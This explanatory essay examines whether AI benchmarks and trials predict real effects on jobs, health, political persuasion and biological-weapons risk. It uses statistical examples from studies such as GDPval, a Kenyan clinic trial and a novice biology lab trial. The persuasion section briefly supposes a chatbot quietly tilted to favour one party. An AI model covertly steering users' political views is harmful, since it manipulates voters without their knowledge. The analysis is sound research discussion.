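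Researchers could test this by comparing each occupation's GDPval score with the change in its employment. With 44 occupations, the observed correlation would have to be at least about 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance. The true correlation would have to be stronger, because GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation and the resulting errors in the scores weaken the observed correlation. A win-or-tie rate of 50% on 30 tasks, for example, has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The comparison would also leave out physical jobs, because GDPval's occupations are all mostly digital. The cheaper benchmarks of Wan and colleagues could cover far more occupations, but they test chatbot answers instead of finished work.

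The difference between age groups shows that test scores alone can't predict employment. GDPval's graders often prefer the AI's work to that of experienced professionals, so if scores determined who lost work, experienced people should be losing it too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from books, while making knowledge gained through practice more useful. A related explanation is that GDPval gives the AI a clear brief and the right files, which an experienced person in an office often prepares for a junior one. A high score may therefore be a better guide to the demand for people who receive briefs than to the demand for people who write them.

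Another check is whether employment changed faster as AI improved. The table shows how well AI did on the Remote Labor Index, the test based on freelance projects, by the time each study's data ended.

| Study | Data end | Result | Best published RLI score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard (Denmark) | December 2024 | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours | None yet; 2.5% in October 2025 |
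| Bergeaud and colleagues (France) | March 2026 | Young people's permanent hires down 28% in exposed jobs and 7.5% in others | 4.2% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (US) | June 2026 | Young people's employment down 11% in exposed jobs and up 10% in others | 4.2% |
| Statistics Canada | August 2026 | Youth hiring rate down 0.2 points in vulnerable jobs and 0.7 in less exposed ones | 15.8% |

The US gap for young workers had already reached 15% in July 2025, when AI agents could do almost none of these projects. Over the next 11 months it grew by another four points, or about 0.4 points a month, compared with nearly 0.5 before July 2025, so the gap has not widened faster as AI has improved. AI may still have contributed, because a chatbot that can't complete a freelance project can still do some of a junior employee's tasks. But this pattern, together with the Danish results and the early fall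 in job advertisements, suggests that other causes account for a good deal of the gap that had opened by mid-2025.

### Why small effects can coexist with high scores

Small effects on employment are not evidence that the test scores are wrong. An earlier version of the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated that chatbot users saved an average of 3% of their time. A worker would save that much if AI halved the time needed for tasks that take up 6% of their hours, however well it scored on those tasks. In the later survey, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, which wouldn't reduce their recorded hours. Wan and colleagues found that privacy rules and companies' own closed software were among the main barriers to saving more time. A test that gives the AI all the files it needs does not include these barriers.

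Effects could grow even if AI stopped improving, because companies can connect it to their systems and change their rules. Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions such as administration. The firms reported limited gains so far, but expected larger ones and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Such forecasts can easily be wrong, as those of the developers in METR's first trial were.

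AI can also improve for years without affecting employment and then have a large effect. The translator who tested AI on 20 contracts, for example, took six hours to translate each one by hand. With AI, each took 15 minutes of setup, plus two hours if the draft was usable or seven if it wasn't. If *p* is the share of usable drafts, her average time per contract is 7.25 − 5*p* hours, so AI saves her time only when *p* is above 25%. If *p* rose from 3% to 16%, she would still have no reason to use AI, and employment data would show no effect. At 41% she would save about 13% of her time, and at 80% she would save 46%. Whether agencies then needed fewer translators would depend on how much more translation their clients ordered.

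## Do trials predict effects on health, persuasion and biological risk?

Employment figures leave out much of what people hope for and fear from AI, including better medical care, manipulated voters and help for someone trying to make a biological weapon. Researchers have run trials on all three subjects. A simple formula shows what else we need to know to predict an effect on a whole population:

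effect on a population = people reached × share who use the system as in the trial × effect per use × how long the effect lasts

Suppose a trial finds that an AI fitness coach gets people to walk an extra 20 minutes a day. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A health service offers the coach to a million people, 10% of them use it as the trial's participants did, and they keep up the extra walking for 30 days. The total is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 20 × 30 = 60 million minutes, or one hour for each person offered the coach. Someone who used the same trial result but assumed that everybody would use the coach and keep up the extra walking for a year would predict about 122 hours each.

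Multiplying averages like this can be misleading if the factors are related. People who gain the most from the coach may also use it the longest, which would make the true total higher than the formula's result. The formula also leaves out effects on people who never use the system, such as the French job seekers who lost out to neighbours with extra help.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases that were more typical, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%.

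Physicians and AI both started with limited information about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because a doctor has to decide what to find out. One AI system answered from the original record, and another graded the final diagnosis. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, the answering system could make up a plausible result for a test that wasn't in the record.

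The physicians' scores depended heavily on the test conditions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that they scored 22% on the hard cases without textbooks and online references, 14 points lower than with them. They also worked alone, and a hospital team would probably have done better. In the earlier paper, 17 of the 21 physicians were in primary care and would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The gap between AI and physicians can be much smaller. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%.

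A better diagnosis improves a patient's health only if it leads to different treatment and that treatment works, and the simulation covered neither step. It also started from information that someone had already written down, so the AI never had to notice, for example, that a patient was short of breath. Presumably few of the patients in these records had minor illnesses such as colds, so the scores are a poor guide to how often the system would order needless tests for people who are basically well.

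Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study will add real patients, but comparing assessments still won't show whether the patients get better.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. They studied AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. AI Consult reads the notes an officer types during a visit and offers advice, with a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful.

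The researchers randomly gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 officers. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the tool with one patient might apply it to the next patient without the tool. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It had failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 other patients (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, however, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

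The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others. If treatment fails more often at that clinic regardless of the tool, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is. The adjustment is sensible, but it is another reason to treat the 23% estimate cautiously. In absolute terms, the estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

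The tool had a clearer effect on the officers' work. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

Better plans did not clearly improve health, partly because treatment rarely failed even without AI, and partly because officers often didn't take the advice. Experts rated the tool's advice as safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 red alerts, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of them and ignored it in 23.2%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought officers had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice.

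The estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients already includes the officers who ignored the tool, so multiplying it in the formula by the share who follow advice would count them twice. The effect could be larger in a clinic where staff follow the advice more often, or in one with lower standards to begin with, since Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback.

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no officer to judge its advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave participants written medical scenarios and randomly assigned some participants a chatbot. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without a chatbot. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better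 at asking for details that people leave out. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, which cites this study, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis for now.

### Changing people's political views

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their view on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed views 41% more than reading a short AI-written message did. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

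When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the change remained. We therefore have estimates for two of the four factors in the formula, the effect per use and how long it lasts. The other two are much harder to learn from this kind of experiment because the researchers paid people to take part.

Participants in persuasion trials are paid to discuss a policy with a chatbot for several minutes, and they usually finish the conversation. Voters who get a link from a campaign can ignore it, or leave after the first argument they dislike. Those who stay are likely to be unusually interested in politics, and many will already support the campaign. Voters also hear from the other side before election day, while trial participants usually give their opinion straight after hearing one side.

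Suppose a campaign sends a chatbot to a million voters, and a conversation changes the vote of 3% of those who complete it. If 1% complete it, and 40% of the changes last until election day, the campaign gains 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 120 votes. If everyone completed it, as a paid participant would, the campaign would gain 12,000. The 40% is close to the experimental results, but the other numbers are invented. Changing someone's view on an issue is also probably easier than changing their vote.

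Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for exposure in *A framework to assess the persuasion risks…*. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. After adding the cost of getting people's attention, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they concluded that those methods were much easier to scale up. The cost estimates come from a simulation, so they are weaker evidence than a field experiment in a real election.

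Getting people's attention is mostly not a problem if the persuasion comes from a chatbot they already use for other things. A company that made its assistant slightly favour one party would not need to send anyone a link. Each conversation might have a far smaller effect than in the experiments, but the assistant could reach many more people, many times. We can't estimate how large that effect would be from an experiment on a single conversation in which the model openly tries to persuade.

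### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge, raising concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in a real laboratory in summer 2025, working on five tasks that served as proxies for the skills of concern. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

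Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI making it 2.6 times as high.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, while the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 27% and 12%. The low actual rates left the trial with little statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

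Other results suggest that AI helped a little. More people succeeded with AI than without it on four of the five tasks, and the same was true for 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis but ran it because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the same result from a planned analysis.

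Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to believe it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial used models from mid-2025, and people are likely to get better at using them. The trial was also easier than reality in some ways, since the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. The result directly covers only novices who had eight weeks to do these tasks with those models.

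### When the average is the wrong thing to measure

For common benefits, the average effect is usually what matters. If AI Consult prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, a health service with a million patients would have 5,000 fewer failures, and could plan around that number without knowing which patients would benefit. But if AI helped just one person make a biological weapon, the harm could be enormous, even if it helped no one else who tried. That person would probably be more skilled or persistent than most people in a trial.

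A small change in the average can accompany a large change in the number of such people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous project requires a score of 100 on a skill scale, and that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. About 430 people in a million could then do it. If AI adds five points to everyone's score, that number rises to about 1,350, more than three times as many. A trial with 77 people in each group would miss a five-point gain almost half the time, and would probably not include anyone with a score above 100.

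AI may also help a few people far more than the rest. If it helps only one novice in 100, a group of 77 has a 46% chance of including no such person. Even if the group does include one, an eight-week trial may be too short to show what that person could do in two years.

The objection that the most skilled people need AI least applies to those who could already succeed alone, but AI could still matter a great deal to people who fall just short. A better objection is that anyone can dismiss a reassuring trial by imagining someone exceptional who wasn't in it. Researchers can partly answer this by recruiting people with some laboratory training, giving them months to practise with AI, and deciding in advance what result would count as reassuring.

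Trials of ordinary novices are still worth running, because a large effect would be alarming. If 40% of the people with AI had finished, the rate the researchers had planned for, there would be little need to speculate about exceptional people. The actual result is much weaker evidence of safety than a 40% completion rate would have been of danger.

Rare harms are hard to detect in medical trials too. During the Kenyan trial, 27 patients went to hospital and six died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these cases to AI Consult. But even with no such harm found among 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,600, or over 600 in a million. Agweyu and colleagues say their trial could not show that care with the tool was as safe as care without it, and that detecting modest differences in rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

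Rare benefits are just as hard to measure. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her hear signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One such child would have changed the AI group's rate of treatment failure by at most 0.02 percentage points, and perhaps not at all, since a missed heart defect may not cause obvious problems within 14 days.

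A health service can keep measuring an AI tool's effects on patients after a trial ends. If it introduces the tool at one clinic after another in random order, it can compare hundreds of thousands of patients with and without the tool, and withdraw the tool if deaths rise. Governments can't safely wait for the same kind of evidence about biological weapons, because the first attack could be a catastrophe. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as trials with harmless stand-ins and tests of what AI can do when experts use it.
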